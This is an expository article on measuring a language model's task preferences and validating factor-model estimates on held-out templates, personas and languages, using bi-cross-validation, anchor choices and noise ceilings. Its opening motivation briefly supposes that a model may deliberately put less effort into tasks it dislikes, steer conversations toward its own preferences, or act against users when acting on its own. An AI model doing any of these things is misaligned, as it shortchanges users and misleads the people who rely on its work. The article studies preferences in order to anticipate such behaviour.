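# Testing estimates of a language model's preferences by predicting its choices in contexts left out of the fit

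## What is being predicted, and why leave contexts out

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. If a researcher offers a model the same choice between two tasks a hundred times, it usually picks one task more often than the other, and researchers call this tendency a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word for a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of tasks, and they take no position on whether any experience lies behind it.

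Researchers give practical reasons for studying a model's preferences. A model may put less effort into tasks it would rather avoid, or steer a conversation toward what it prefers. When it acts on its own, its preferences may conflict with the user's. Some philosophers also base claims about the welfare of AI systems on such preferences. A list of past choices is of little use for these purposes, because people want a few numbers that predict what the model will choose in situations nobody has tried yet.

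### One choice between two tasks

Suppose a researcher labels two tasks A and B and instructs a model to name exactly one. One task is to sort forty words into alphabetical order, and the other is to write eight one-sentence metaphors for abstract nouns. This is a forced choice, and the two tasks are its items. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of task, but they compared each task only with a longer version of itself. Items can also be outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had models answer with a single letter.

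Models normally draw their replies at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the question, and they swap the order of the options because some models favour whichever comes first. If the metaphors win 80 runs out of 100, the preference is a frequency of 80%.

A utility is a number that the researcher fits to each item. Given two items, the model should choose the one with the higher utility more often, and the wider the gap, the more often it should do so. For 500 items, 500 utilities summarize the choices across 124,750 pairs. But if a model picks metaphors over sorting, sorting over unit conversion and unit conversion over metaphors, no three utilities can reproduce those choices. This is why Mazeika and colleagues treat the closeness of the fit as a measure of how coherent a model's preferences are.

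*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two options combines strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into one answer. Repeating the question recovers some of the information about strength, but not everything that was lost. For example, if a model always answers "A" whichever item is listed there, and the researcher swaps the order, each item wins half the time, so the totals look the same as those of a model with no preference between the items.

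Economics also distinguishes stated from revealed preferences, since what people say about themselves often differs from what they do. A model's stated preference is what it says it prefers, and its revealed preference is what its choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied these terms to language models, where the two are harder to tell apart. For example, a model that replies "B" when asked which of two outcomes it would prefer could be making a statement or a choice. Mazeika and colleagues classify such replies as stated preferences. Gu, Wang and Han count any option a model takes in a described situation, such as a runaway trolley scenario, as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley is hypothetical and the answer has no consequences for the model. In their own experiments, the model names a task on the first line of its reply and then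 has to do it.

Their usage is stricter and easier to defend, but it only works for items that a model can carry out on the spot, which excludes being given a parrot, for example.

### Contexts, factors and the preference core

The context of a choice is everything around it except the options. It includes the prompt template (the fixed wording into which the researcher inserts the two options), the persona (a character the prompt assigns to the model), the language, and any earlier text.

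A model's preferences can depend on the context of the question. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between the same pairs of names, numbers and invented cities using 50 wordings of one question. The wording changed the strength and sometimes the direction of the preferences. Some shifts make sense, such as the model overwhelmingly choosing the alphabetically first name when asked which of two it would "put first". The researchers found no obvious reason for most of the others.

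Changing a model's persona can shift its preferences more than changing the wording of a prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, report that an "evil" persona's preferences are somewhat opposite to those of the same model in its default role as a helpful assistant. Preferences may also vary with language. Wang and colleagues worked only in English and list this as a limitation, because earlier research had found that models show different cultural tendencies in different languages.

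The claim "the model prefers metaphors to sorting" is incomplete without a context, such as the wording of the prompt, the role the model is given, or the language. The preference core is the part of a model's preferences that stays the same across contexts, so it can be described without specifying one. The core could include nearly all of the model's preferences, with contexts adding a little noise, or it could be empty, in which case the model would in effect be a different chooser for each prompt.

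Most researchers would guess at something in between, which a factor model can represent. A factor is a scale on which every item has a score, such as one that runs from drudgery to invention, with word-sorting near one end and metaphors near the other. An item's score is the same in every context, but contexts differ in their loading on the factor, which is how strongly, and in which direction, the scores affect choices. A plain assistant prompt might push choices towards invention, a persona who loves order might push them towards drudgery, and a third prompt might make the factor irrelevant. To get an item's utility in a given context, the researcher multiplies the item's score on each factor by the context's loading on that factor and adds up the results. A model with only a few factors is called low-rank.

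"Drudgery to invention" is a label made up for the example. The fitting procedure finds its lines from the choices alone, and people name them afterwards if they can. Wang and colleagues instead start by having models label questions for features such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be, then measure how much each feature affects the choices. Both approaches rest on the intuition that a few properties of the items largely determine the choices.

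Two contexts can share a factor without sharing a core. Suppose an evil persona and a helpful assistant both sort tasks by harmfulness, but the persona prefers the harmful ones and the assistant prefers the harmless ones. They share the factor but rank the tasks in opposite orders. A core also requires a stable loading, meaning that at least one factor affects choices in the same direction and with about the same strength in every context.

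### Four kinds of unseen choice

A researcher can test estimates of a model's preferences by using them to predict choices that were left out of the fit. How strongly a correct prediction supports the estimates depends on how those choices differ from the ones used in the fit.

The easiest case is a held-out pair, meaning a new pair of items in a known context. For example, the fit might use many choices involving word-sorting and many involving metaphors, each against other tasks and always in one English template. The researcher then predicts how the model will choose between the two in that template. Success supports the claim that the model's choices there are consistent enough to be summarized by one number per item. It is not evidence about other templates, because a model that reversed all its preferences whenever someone reworded the question could still pass.

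Predicting choices about a new item is harder, because an item that never appeared in the fit has no estimated utility. The predictor needs other information, such as a list of the item's features or the model's internal activity while it processes the task. Gilg and colleagues use internal activity, and they test their predictor first on tasks left out of the fit and then on whole topics left out of it. The second test is stricter because tasks on the same topic can be very similar, as arithmetic problems are. Success on new items lets a researcher say what kind of thing the preference attaches to, for example that it attaches to tedium and not to the exact wording of a task.

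A leave-context-out test excludes from the fit every choice made under some template, persona or language. In the easier version, the researcher uses a few choices from the new context, called anchor choices, to estimate its loadings, and then predicts the rest. Success supports the claim that the context is a new mixture of familiar factors. Zero-shot prediction uses no anchor choices. It succeeds only if the researcher knew in advance how the context would change the model's choices or correctly assumed that it would not change them. Having a core means that the context does not change the model's choices.

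How far such a result generalizes depends on how different the withheld contexts were from those used in the fit. Leaving out all personas, or all prompts in Hindi, is a much stronger test than leaving out one paraphrase when the other forty-nine are near copies of it. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this dependence explicit for models of human choice. Its basic guarantees about error in a new domain require that domain to come from the same pool as the old ones, and it uses a modified procedure when that condition fails. As of October 2026, no published study appears to fit a factor model of one language model's preferences across templates, personas and languages and then score it on withheld ones, though existing experiments each do part of this.

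The hardest case is predicting a new kind of behaviour, where the model has no A or B to pick. It might write an essay, hold a conversation, or work as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools such as a web search or a command line. Besides running forced choices, Wang and colleagues told models that they had some free time and let them write whatever they liked or, in separate sessions, use tools however they liked. Before utilities can predict any of this, somebody has to decide what in an essay counts as picking an item, and that decision can determine whether the test succeeds. Success is most valuable here, because the utilities then describe what the model tends to do, not only how it answers one type of question.

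A test can also combine these cases by putting a new item into a new context. Biologists met the same problem in predicting which proteins bind to each other. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows Park and Marcotte's scheme, which sorts test pairs by whether the training data contained both proteins, only one, or neither. A single accuracy figure pooled over all three groups would not show which kind of prediction had worked.

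### Why a close fit proves little

Checking how well the estimates reproduce the choices they were fitted to is not enough, because a flexible enough model can reproduce any choices. *Description, prediction and causation*, a review of methods for studying child development, describes a demonstration with 100 cases and 51 unrelated random variables. Using 50 of the variables to predict the remaining one appeared to explain 60% of its variation, although the true figure was zero.

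Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) describe a less extreme case. With 50 people and 20 weak predictors, the fitted equation explains on average 45% of the variation in the sample used to fit it, but 2% in new data. The equation fits chance patterns in the original sample, which statisticians call overfitting.

Factor models have this problem because the researcher chooses the number of factors. Ten factors can exactly reproduce any utilities from ten contexts, even random ones, so a perfect fit of that kind rules nothing out. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler make the same criticism of theories with adjustable parameters in general. They point out that readers can't learn from a good fit alone what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, or whether any plausible result would have counted against the theory.

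Testing on held-out pairs guards against ordinary overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the model's preferences have a core that is shared across contexts. A summary that gives each context its own utilities, with nothing in common between them, would predict held-out pairs in those contexts well, perhaps better than a summary with a core, but it couldn't predict choices in a new context. Averaging the utilities over all contexts doesn't establish a core either, since any collection of contexts has an average. If forty of fifty prompts are paraphrases of one another, the average will look stable, but ten new personas may shift it. A claim about a core applies to contexts beyond those used in the fit, so the evidence for it has to come from contexts that were left out.

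The two kinds of test can rank summaries differently. In the lottery choices that Andrews and colleagues studied, flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted choices slightly better than standard economic models within most groups of subjects, but carried over less reliably to new groups.

Even on a withheld context, though, a factor model can score well without having captured how contexts differ. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) studied programs that predict which drugs act on which proteins. On ordinary test sets, simple predictors that used only how often each protein or drug appeared in positive cases did about as well as complex ones. The equivalent in preference data is an item's general popularity. If a language model chooses harmless tasks over harmful ones under almost every prompt, a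 predictor that ignores the context will get many choices right in a new one. That success supports the claim that the language model has a core of preferences, since the core is the popularity that persists in unseen contexts. To show that a factor model has also captured how contexts differ, it has to be more accurate than the predictor that ignores them.

Ahmadian and colleagues also object to withholding items entirely. In their field, it uses up scarce data, and closely related items left in the training set can still reveal the answer. The second problem applies directly to paraphrased prompts. The first applies much less, because a researcher who needs more choices can prompt the model again, and Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 on computing for all twenty of their models.

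A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model's answers in the withheld context may vary so much from run to run that no predictor could have done well, or there may have been too few anchor choices. The model may also have a core of preferences that holds across one kind of context but not another. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences shared by a model's different personas and found no clear sign of them. Their result leaves open whether a single persona keeps its preferences when only the wording or the language changes.

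## How a factor model is fitted on some contexts and tested on others

A test on withheld contexts uses one list of items and many contexts. Under each template, persona and language in the study, the researcher collects repeated forced choices between items from the list and counts the wins. The rest is simple arithmetic on the counts, but a researcher can easily let information about a withheld context slip into the fit, and then the test proves much less than it seems to.

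### From choices to utilities

The researcher first turns the wins in each context into one utility per item. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a Thurstonian model, in which an item's utility varies a little from one question to the next. Each time the language model compares items x and y, chance supplies a value for x and a value for y, each from a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ, and the higher value wins. The probability that x wins is then

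$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the centres of two items are 1 apart and both spreads are 1. The better item wins 76% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. The fitting program searches for the centres and spreads that come closest to the observed wins.

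The Bradley-Terry model is simpler. Each item has a single number u, and

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

Statisticians call this S-shaped curve the logistic function. Equal utilities give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-utility option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If a language model picks metaphors over word-sorting in 80 runs out of 100, the estimated gap between their utilities is about 1.39. If it picks metaphors in all 100, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the fitting program needs a penalty on large utilities to keep the estimates finite.

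Both formulas use only the difference between two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility in a context changes no prediction. The researcher therefore has to fix a zero point, usually by making the utilities in each context average to zero. The Thurstonian model also leaves the scale undetermined, because doubling every centre and every spread gives the same probabilities. If the researcher compares contexts after rescaling each one's utilities to a common range, a prompt that makes the language model's choices decisive will look the same as one that makes them inconsistent. The worked example below uses the Bradley-Terry model because its amount of randomness is fixed, so a wider range of utilities always means more decisive choices.

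With 500 items and 50 contexts, there are about 6.2 million combinations of pair and context, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues faced this problem in a single context and wrote a procedure that repeatedly chooses the pair expected to be most informative. They report that it gave higher accuracy than the same number of random pairs. For a leave-out test, a researcher has to set the test choices aside before such a procedure starts, because each answer affects which pair it chooses next.

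### From utilities to factors

The utilities now form a table with one row per context and one column per item. The factor model describes the cell for context c and item i as

$$u_{ci} = m_c + \sum_{f=1}^{k} l_{cf}\, s_{if} + \text{noise}$$

Here m is the average utility in the context, l is the context's loading on factor f, s is the item's score on that factor, and k is the number of factors. The average m cancels in every forced choice because both options share it. In this equation, a preference core is a factor whose loading is about the same in every context.

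Take four tasks and one factor, the scale from drudgery to invention. Writing metaphors scores 2, naming imaginary towns scores 1, converting units scores −1 and sorting words scores −2. Three templates go into the fit, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. A persona who loves order has a loading of −0.4, and the researcher withholds it. Without noise, the utilities are these:

| Context | Loading | Item 1 (metaphors) | Item 2 (town names) | Item 3 (unit conversion) | Item 4 (word-sorting) |
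|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Template 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Template 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Withheld persona | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In a real study, the researcher sees only the utilities and has to recover the loadings and scores from them, usually with the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD breaks any table into a sum of simple tables, ordered from largest to smallest, each of which is one column of loadings multiplied by one row of scores. The sum of the first k simple tables is the closest k-factor approximation to the original table, measured by squared error.

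Mazeika and colleagues built something close to such a table. They had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model, simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, and computed each one's utilities for 150 proposals on US policy. They added rows for other language models and reduced the whole table to two principal components, or factors. The main component separated left from right. The resulting map covers only the positions already in the table, and such a map can look convincing even if its axes would not help to place a politician who was left out.

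One can also skip the utilities, put the factor equation directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, and fit loadings and scores to the choices. This avoids treating a utility estimated from three comparisons as if it were as reliable as one estimated from three hundred. The advantage of estimating a table of utilities first is that statisticians have spent decades working out how to test low-rank summaries of tables.

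### What to leave out of the table

The simplest split hides random cells of the table. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (Perry, 2009) describes a standard way to predict them. A program fills each gap with the average of its column, fits k factors to the completed table, replaces its guesses with the fitted values, and repeats the last two steps until the fit to the visible cells stops improving. The researcher then compares the final guesses with the hidden values.

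Hiding random cells is a good way to choose the number of factors. Perry simulated 100 tables, each with 100 rows, 50 columns, six strong factors, and noise that was stronger in some rows and columns than in others. Hiding random cells gave the best number of factors in 97 of the tables, and hiding rectangular blocks, the method described below, did so in 32. Perry warns that this may exaggerate the difference, because when the block method missed, it chose too many factors, and one or two extra factors add little error.

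Hiding random cells overstates how well the model predicts choices in new contexts. Suppose the table has 50 contexts and 500 items and the researcher hides a tenth of the cells. Each context still has about 450 items in the fit, which is enough to estimate its loadings. In the example, if the only hidden cell is the persona's utility for metaphors, the other three cells in that row show that the persona's loading is negative, and the prediction comes out right. This shows that the table has few factors, but not whether anyone could have predicted the persona's choices before seeing any of them. Paraphrased templates inflate the accuracy further, because the hidden cell has near-copies in other rows.

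Hiding a whole column tests prediction for a new item. The item has no score until the researcher estimates one from a few choices about it or from its features.

The leave-context-out test hides whole rows. Perry points out that researchers can easily make the mistake of fitting the factors on some rows, finding the loadings that best reproduce a withheld row, and reporting how close the reproduction comes. The error then falls with every added factor, regardless of the true number of factors, because the withheld row is used to predict itself. It can reach zero when there are as many factors as items. The researcher therefore has to estimate a context's loadings from some of its choices and score the prediction on others. Hiding a block of rows and columns together enforces this.

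### Bi-cross-validation

Statisticians call the block method bi-cross-validation. An early version for crop trials hid one cell at a time, in tables where one side listed plant varieties and the other listed the places where they grew. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-Cross-Validation of the SVD and the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, extended it to blocks of any size, since one cell at a time means 2,000 separate fits for a table of only 50 by 40. The researcher picks some contexts and some items to withhold and sorts the table so that it falls into four parts:

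$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}$$

- A holds the withheld contexts' utilities for the withheld items, which the researcher hides and tries to predict.
- B holds the withheld contexts' utilities for all the other items.
- C holds the fitted contexts' utilities for the withheld items.
- D holds the fitted contexts' utilities for the other items.

The researcher reduces D to its k largest factors and predicts

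$$\hat{A} = B\,\left(\hat{D}^{(k)}\right)^{+} C$$

The plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for tables that have no exact inverse. The factors come from D alone. B gives the withheld contexts' loadings on those factors, and C gives the withheld items' scores on them.

The table of four tasks is small enough to do by hand. Let A be the persona's utility for metaphors. Then B is the persona's row for the other three tasks (−0.4, 0.4, 0.8), C is the metaphors column for the three templates (2.0, 1.6, 1.0), and D is the three-by-three table that remains. D has a single factor, with item scores 1, −1 and −2 and loadings 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. Matching B to the item scores gives

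$$\frac{(-0.4)(1) + (0.4)(-1) + (0.8)(-2)}{1^2+1^2+2^2} = \frac{-2.4}{6} = -0.4$$

which is the persona's loading. Matching C to the template loadings gives

$$\frac{(2.0)(1.0) + (1.6)(0.8) + (1.0)(0.5)}{1.0^2+0.8^2+0.5^2} = \frac{3.78}{1.89} = 2$$

which is the score for metaphors. Their product is −0.8, the correct value.

Owen and Perry prove that the formula is exact whenever there is no noise and D contains all the factors. Let L₁ and L₂ be the loadings of the withheld and fitted contexts, and S₁ and S₂ the scores of the withheld and other items. Then A = L₁S₁, B = L₁S₂, C = L₂S₁ and D = L₂S₂. The pseudoinverse of D is S₂⁺L₂⁺, so

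$$B D^{+} C = L_1\,(S_2 S_2^{+})\,(L_2^{+} L_2)\,S_1 = L_1 S_1 = A$$

because both products in brackets equal the identity, which acts like multiplying by 1.

The condition on D matters in practice because a factor expressed only in the withheld contexts leaves no trace in D, so the formula can't predict its effect. Owen and Perry regard this as partly a virtue, because a pattern confined to one cell or one row may be noise. But if the withheld persona is the only context in which preferences depend on whether a task involves animals, no fit to the other contexts will reveal that. As a remedy, they suggest randomly rotating the table so that every factor spreads over all rows. This helps with finding the number of factors but not with testing transfer, since each row of the rotated table blends all the contexts, including the withheld ones.

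The example also has a leak. The utilities in each row add up to zero, so the persona's other three values (−0.4, 0.4 and 0.8) reveal that the hidden one is −0.8 without any factor model. Real tables can leak in the same way if the researcher computes a context's utilities from all its choices and then deletes a cell, because each utility comes from comparisons with other items. To avoid this, the researcher removes the withheld choices before computing the utilities and measures every utility relative to the average of the remaining items. In the example, the persona's average over items 2, 3 and 4 is 0.27. The formula then correctly predicts that the utility of metaphors is 1.07 below that average.

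Owen and Perry find a related fault in an older method by Eastment and Krzanowski, which took the sign of each factor's contribution from a fit to the complete table, including the withheld cell. That sign is almost all a researcher would want to predict about the persona.

Rotating the factors, for example by replacing "drudgery to invention" and "harmless to harmful" with two blends of them, doesn't change any prediction, so this test gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

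### How many factors, and how large a block

To choose the number of factors, the researcher divides the contexts and the items into groups, lets each combination of groups serve as the withheld block in turn, and adds up the squared errors:

$$\mathrm{BCV}(k) = \sum_{\text{blocks}} \left\lVert A - B\left(\hat{D}^{(k)}\right)^{+} C \right\rVert^2$$

The best k has the smallest total. Unlike the error on the fitted cells, this total can rise when k is too large, because extra factors fit noise in D that doesn't recur in A.

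The size of the held-out block affects how many factors the test selects. Owen and Perry calculated that in a 1,000 by 1,000 table of pure noise, where the right number of factors is zero, adding one factor raises the expected squared error by about 0.025% if the held-out blocks are tiny and by about 0.05% if they take half the rows and half the columns. Larger blocks therefore make spurious factors easier to reject, but they leave less data in D for fitting, which makes real factors harder to find.

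On 60 simulated tables of 1,000 by 1,000, withholding blocks of 500 by 500 gave the best possible number of factors every time. When the other sizes gave the wrong number, blocks of 200 by 200 generally gave too many factors and blocks of 800 by 800 too few. One group of tables contained fifty real factors of equal strength, all weak relative to the noise. The best choice for these tables was to use none of the factors, because estimating them added more error than it removed. The 200 by 200 blocks gave about 43 factors on average, which was closest to the true count but produced the worst predictions.

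The standard advice is to hold out half the rows and half the columns, but this may not suit preference data. In Owen and Perry's smaller simulation, with tables of 50 by 40, held-out blocks of up to 10 by 10 did well, and blocks of 25 by 20 were not among the best. A preference study may well have 500 items, but it is unlikely to have 1,000 contexts. The 50 wordings that Blumer and colleagues used are many by current standards.

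For tables that are far from square, *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (Owen and Wang, 2015) uses a rule that Perry derived. D should contain about 22% of the cells when the table is square (roughly half the rows and half the columns), but only 3.5% when one side is fifty times as long as the other. Owen and Wang also keep D as close to square as they can. For 10 contexts and 500 items, this would leave 9 contexts and about 19 items in D. The rule comes from a limit in which both sides of the table grow very large, so a researcher with ten contexts shouldn't rely on it. Still, it shows that having many items does little to make up for having few contexts.

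Owen and Wang also allow for some columns being noisier than others, as is sure to happen in preference tables. They alternate between estimating the factors and estimating each column's noise, and stop after three rounds because further rounds can drive one column's estimated noise towards zero, which makes the fit break down. They also sort factors by strength, and call a factor "harmful" if it is strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate well enough to improve the predictions. In 6,000 simulated tables with moderately uneven noise, bi-cross-validation found the best number of factors 52% of the time. It beat the five rival methods, but found the best number only 28% of the time for the smaller tables, compared with 75% for the larger ones.

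Real data can be less tidy than simulations. Owen and Perry analysed a test in which 3,778 students answered 260 questions, which gives a table much like one of contexts and items. A single factor captured about 60% of the mean square, yet bi-cross-validation chose 14 factors. Other factors can therefore carry signal even when one factor, such as the general popularity of items, dominates. Hiding random cells and hiding blocks can also give different results. Perry tried both on recordings from 49 neurons while a monkey performed 27 movement tasks. Hiding random cells suggested 13 factors, but when he hid blocks, the error kept falling up to the largest number of factors he tried.

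Roy, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Robust Rank Estimation for Noisy Matrices*, raise two objections to methods of this type. The first is that they can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible blocks grows rapidly as the blocks get larger. This is mostly avoidable, since not every block has to be tried. Owen and Perry divided their large tables at random only once for each block size, and when the factors were strong, ten repetitions gave almost identical error curves. The second objection is that a few extreme values can distort the result, and this applies directly to preferences. An item that loses every comparison under one persona can get a very large negative utility there, and squared error gives that cell a lot of weight.

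### A context with no loading

Bi-cross-validation uses some choices from the withheld contexts, those in B. A new context with no recorded choices has no loading, so the researcher can either assume one or collect a few answers in that context.

Zero-shot prediction assumes a weight for the held-out context, and the simplest choice is the average of the fitted contexts' weights. In the example, that is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.77. The predicted utilities for the persona are then 1.53, 0.77, −0.77 and −1.53, with metaphors first and word-sorting last. The persona's real order is the reverse, so the prediction is wrong on all six pairs of the four items, where random guessing would get about three right.

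If the persona's loading had been 0.1, the same prediction would have been right on all six pairs. With one factor, the order of the items depends only on the sign of the loading, and its size affects only how often the preferred item wins. A perfect score on such pairs therefore shows only that the researcher guessed the sign correctly. With several factors, the order also depends on the relative sizes of the loadings.

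The average loading is a crude guess, and knowing something about the context may improve it. For example, a researcher could give a new Hindi prompt the average loading of the other Hindi prompts. This isn't possible for the first persona added to a table of plain templates, because the table has no similar prompts to average.

For anchored prediction, suppose the researcher asks the persona about item 1 (metaphors) and item 2 (town names), and that, for now, the answer has no noise. The utility difference is −0.8 − (−0.4) = −0.4, and the item scores differ by 2 − 1 = 1. Dividing the utility difference by the score difference gives a loading of −0.4, which is the true value. This loading predicts the correct order for all five other pairs. The anchor pair doesn't count towards the prediction score.

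Real answers are noisy. Under the logistic formula, a utility gap of −0.4 means that the persona picks metaphors over town names 40% of the time. If the researcher asks ten times, there is about a 17% chance that metaphors win six or more. The estimated loading is then positive, and the prediction is again wrong on every remaining pair. There is about a 20% chance of a five-five tie, which gives a loading of zero and no prediction. In the remaining 63% of cases the loading has the right sign, though its size may be well off. For example, three wins in ten give a loading of −0.85, more than twice the true value. Asking a hundred times reduces the chance of a wrong sign to about 2%.

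Items 1 and 4, metaphors and word-sorting, make a better anchor pair because they are 4 points apart on the factor. Their utilities under the persona differ by −1.6, so the persona picks metaphors only 17% of the time. If the researcher asks ten questions about this pair, most answers wrongly favor metaphors about once in 400 tries, and the answers tie about once in 75. The researcher knows the item scores from the fitted contexts, so they can choose anchor pairs with widely separated scores before asking any questions in the new context.

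Each additional factor requires more anchor choices. If the tasks also differ in harmfulness, a preference for word-sorting over metaphors might come from a taste for drudgery or from a difference in harm. The researcher needs at least as many anchor pairs as factors, and the pairs have to differ in how they combine the factors. In practice, noise raises the number well above that minimum. This is another reason to leave out weak factors, whose estimates may be only error.

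The two approaches can also be combined by starting from the average loading and adjusting it to fit the anchor choices. This makes the estimate less noisy when the new context resembles the old ones. It would work badly for the persona, because fitted loadings between 0.5 and 1.0 make a loading of −0.4 seem very unlikely, and ten ambiguous answers might not be enough to correct the estimate.

For a final test, the researcher should keep some contexts out of every earlier step, including the choice of the number of factors. With fifty contexts, the researcher could set aside ten and run bi-cross-validation on the other forty. Owen and Perry assign rows to groups at random, which suits their purpose of finding the number of factors. For a test of transfer, it is better to withhold every context of one kind, such as all the personas, because ten chosen at random will mostly be paraphrases of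 prompts in the fit. The researcher can then make zero-shot predictions for the ten, collect the anchor choices, and predict again. Apart from noise, any improvement in the second round comes from loadings that could not have been predicted from the fitted contexts. Both rounds should be judged against simpler predictors on the same choices and against how consistently the language model answers a repeated question.

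## How to score the predictions

If the withheld persona's true loading had been 0.1, the zero-shot prediction would have been right about the winner of every pair but far off on the strength of the preferences. It gives metaphors a 96% chance of beating word-sorting, when they would win only 60% of the time. Whether such a prediction counts as a success depends on whether the measure scores only the winner or also the strength of the preference.

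### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of pairs predicted correctly. The predicted choice in each pair is the item with the higher estimated utility, and the researcher counts how often the language model chooses it. Mazeika and colleagues first turn each observed choice frequency into a hard label, so a 60% preference and a 100% preference both count as one win.

Log loss scores the predicted probability. If the language model picks an item in a share p of runs and the predictor gave that item a probability of q, the loss is

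$$-\left[\,p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\right]$$

and lower is better. A predictor that always answers 50% scores 0.69 on every pair. The 96% prediction scores 1.28, when the best possible score for that pair is 0.67. A predictor can therefore name every winner and still do much worse than one that knows nothing. The loss has no upper limit, since a prediction of 100% followed by one contrary answer makes it infinite, so it makes sense to cap predictions at something like 99%.

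Correlation compares the predicted utilities of all the items with the observed ones. It is 1 when the predicted utilities plotted against the observed ones lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the persona prediction scores 1 even though its utilities are nearly eight times too large.

The squared error in bi-cross-validation does depend on scale, but it penalizes equal errors in the utility gap equally, however much they change the predicted choice frequencies. Predicting a gap of 6 when the true gap is 5 gets the same penalty as predicting 1 when the true gap is 0, although the first error moves the predicted frequency only from 99.3% to 99.8% and the second moves it from 50% to 73%. Squared error is a reasonable way to choose the number of factors, but log loss on the choices is a better final score.

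### From a correlation to pair agreement

Many studies report only a correlation between the utilities in two contexts. If the utilities follow a bell curve across items and contain no noise, a short formula converts this correlation into the share of choices on which the two contexts agree.

Pick two items at random. Each context has a utility gap between them, and across random pairs the two gaps correlate at r, just as the utilities do. The second gap is then a mixture of the first gap, with weight r, and an independent part, with weight √(1 − r²). Plot the first gap on one axis and the independent part on the other. The points scatter evenly in all directions around the centre. One straight line through the centre separates the pairs on which context 1 prefers the first item from the rest, and another line does the same for context 2. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). The contexts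 disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the two contexts agree on 86% of pairs, and at 0.5 they agree on 67%, compared with 50% by chance. Even at 0.99, they disagree on about one pair in 22.

Measured accuracy can be lower than the accuracy the formula gives. Gilg and colleagues trained a model to behave as a sadist and predicted its utilities from its internal activity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the utilities. The formula converts that to 75% of pairs predicted correctly, but they measured 66%. They note that the trained model's refusals added noise to the fitted utilities, and noisy choices would lower pair accuracy too.

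### The noise ceiling

If a language model picks one item of a pair in 70% of runs, the best way to predict a single answer is to name that item every time, which is right 70% of the time. The same strategy scores 100% when predictions are compared with the model's majority answer. So a reported accuracy of 70% could be perfect or mediocre, depending on whether the researcher scored predictions against single answers or majority answers. For a set of pairs, the highest possible accuracy on single answers is the average, over pairs, of the share of runs in which the model picks its more frequent choice.

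Having few runs also limits how accurately the majority answer can be predicted. If a model has a 70% chance of choosing an item on each run, that item wins a majority of ten runs 85% of the time, ties 10% of the time, and loses 5% of the time.

Researchers can also easily set the ceiling too high. If a model is indifferent between two items, ten runs usually won't split five to five, and on average the model chooses the leading item in 62% of them. A researcher who estimates the ceiling from those ten runs will therefore, on average, put it at 62%, when the true ceiling is 50%. Researchers can avoid this error by finding the leading item in one set of runs and counting how often the model chooses it in another. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) likewise calls for cross-validating both an economic model's error and the lowest achievable error.

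Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason. Suppose a researcher runs the whole experiment twice in one context and the two sets of utilities correlate at 0.8. Even a perfect predictor will correlate with either set at about 0.89, the square root of 0.8.

*The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) gives the general argument with planets and stock prices. Known features predict the motions of planets well and stock movements badly, so the same accuracy means different things in the two fields. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) turned this into a score, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) writes as

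$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

For example, if a simple baseline predicts 68% of single answers, a factor model predicts 74% and the ceiling is 80%, the errors are 32, 26 and 20 points. The factor model removes 6 of the 12 points of error that could be removed, so its completeness is one half. Economists can estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the answer to each question from past answers to the same question. This method suits language models unusually well, because a researcher can ask the same question any number of times without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

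The highest accuracy a predictor can reach depends on the information it uses. A predictor that ignores the context has a lower maximum accuracy than one that uses it, and loadings can improve accuracy by at most the difference. If that difference is only one percentage point, completeness becomes a ratio of two small, noisy numbers, and the researcher should report the raw accuracies instead.

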